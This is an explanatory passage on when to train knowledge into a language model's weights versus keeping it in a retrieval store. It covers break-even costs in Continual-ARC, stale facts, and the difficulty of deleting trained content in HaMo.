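The Continual-ARC figures show that training can take a very large number of calls to pay for itself. Training cost about $1,250, and the store that came closest to it on familiar puzzles added 89,000 tokens to every prompt. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, that text costs about 0.9 cents per call, so training would pay for itself after roughly 140,000 calls. If a good search could reduce the text to 700 tokens, it would take about 18 million. Reusing the processed prompt between calls would raise both numbers further.

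Saving tokens is therefore rarely a good enough reason to train, and training is better justified when the weights can do something the store can't. In Continual-ARC, only weight training clearly helped with new rules, and in HaMo the store helped little until the model had learned to carry out the strategies in it. Procedures and habits that apply to many tasks are good candidates for training, especially when no obvious search query would find them. A price that changes weekly, a customer's address or the wording of a contract belongs in the store.

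Frequent retrieval alone is a poor reason to train content into the weights. The mayor's name may be the most requested record in a town's store, but it may be out of date after the next election. A system should also check how long the content is likely to stay valid and whether training improves the model's performance on new cases. HaMo's selection rule measures only how widely a strategy applies, not whether it will remain correct.

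Consolidation also makes deletion harder, because a fact learned in the weights remains there after its record is removed. Deleting the record after training saves some space, but it removes the source needed for later correction or replay. HaMo has an option to discard cards once the model has trained on the corresponding examples. Bi and colleagues left it off in all their experiments, so they did not test whether the trained model could work without the cards.
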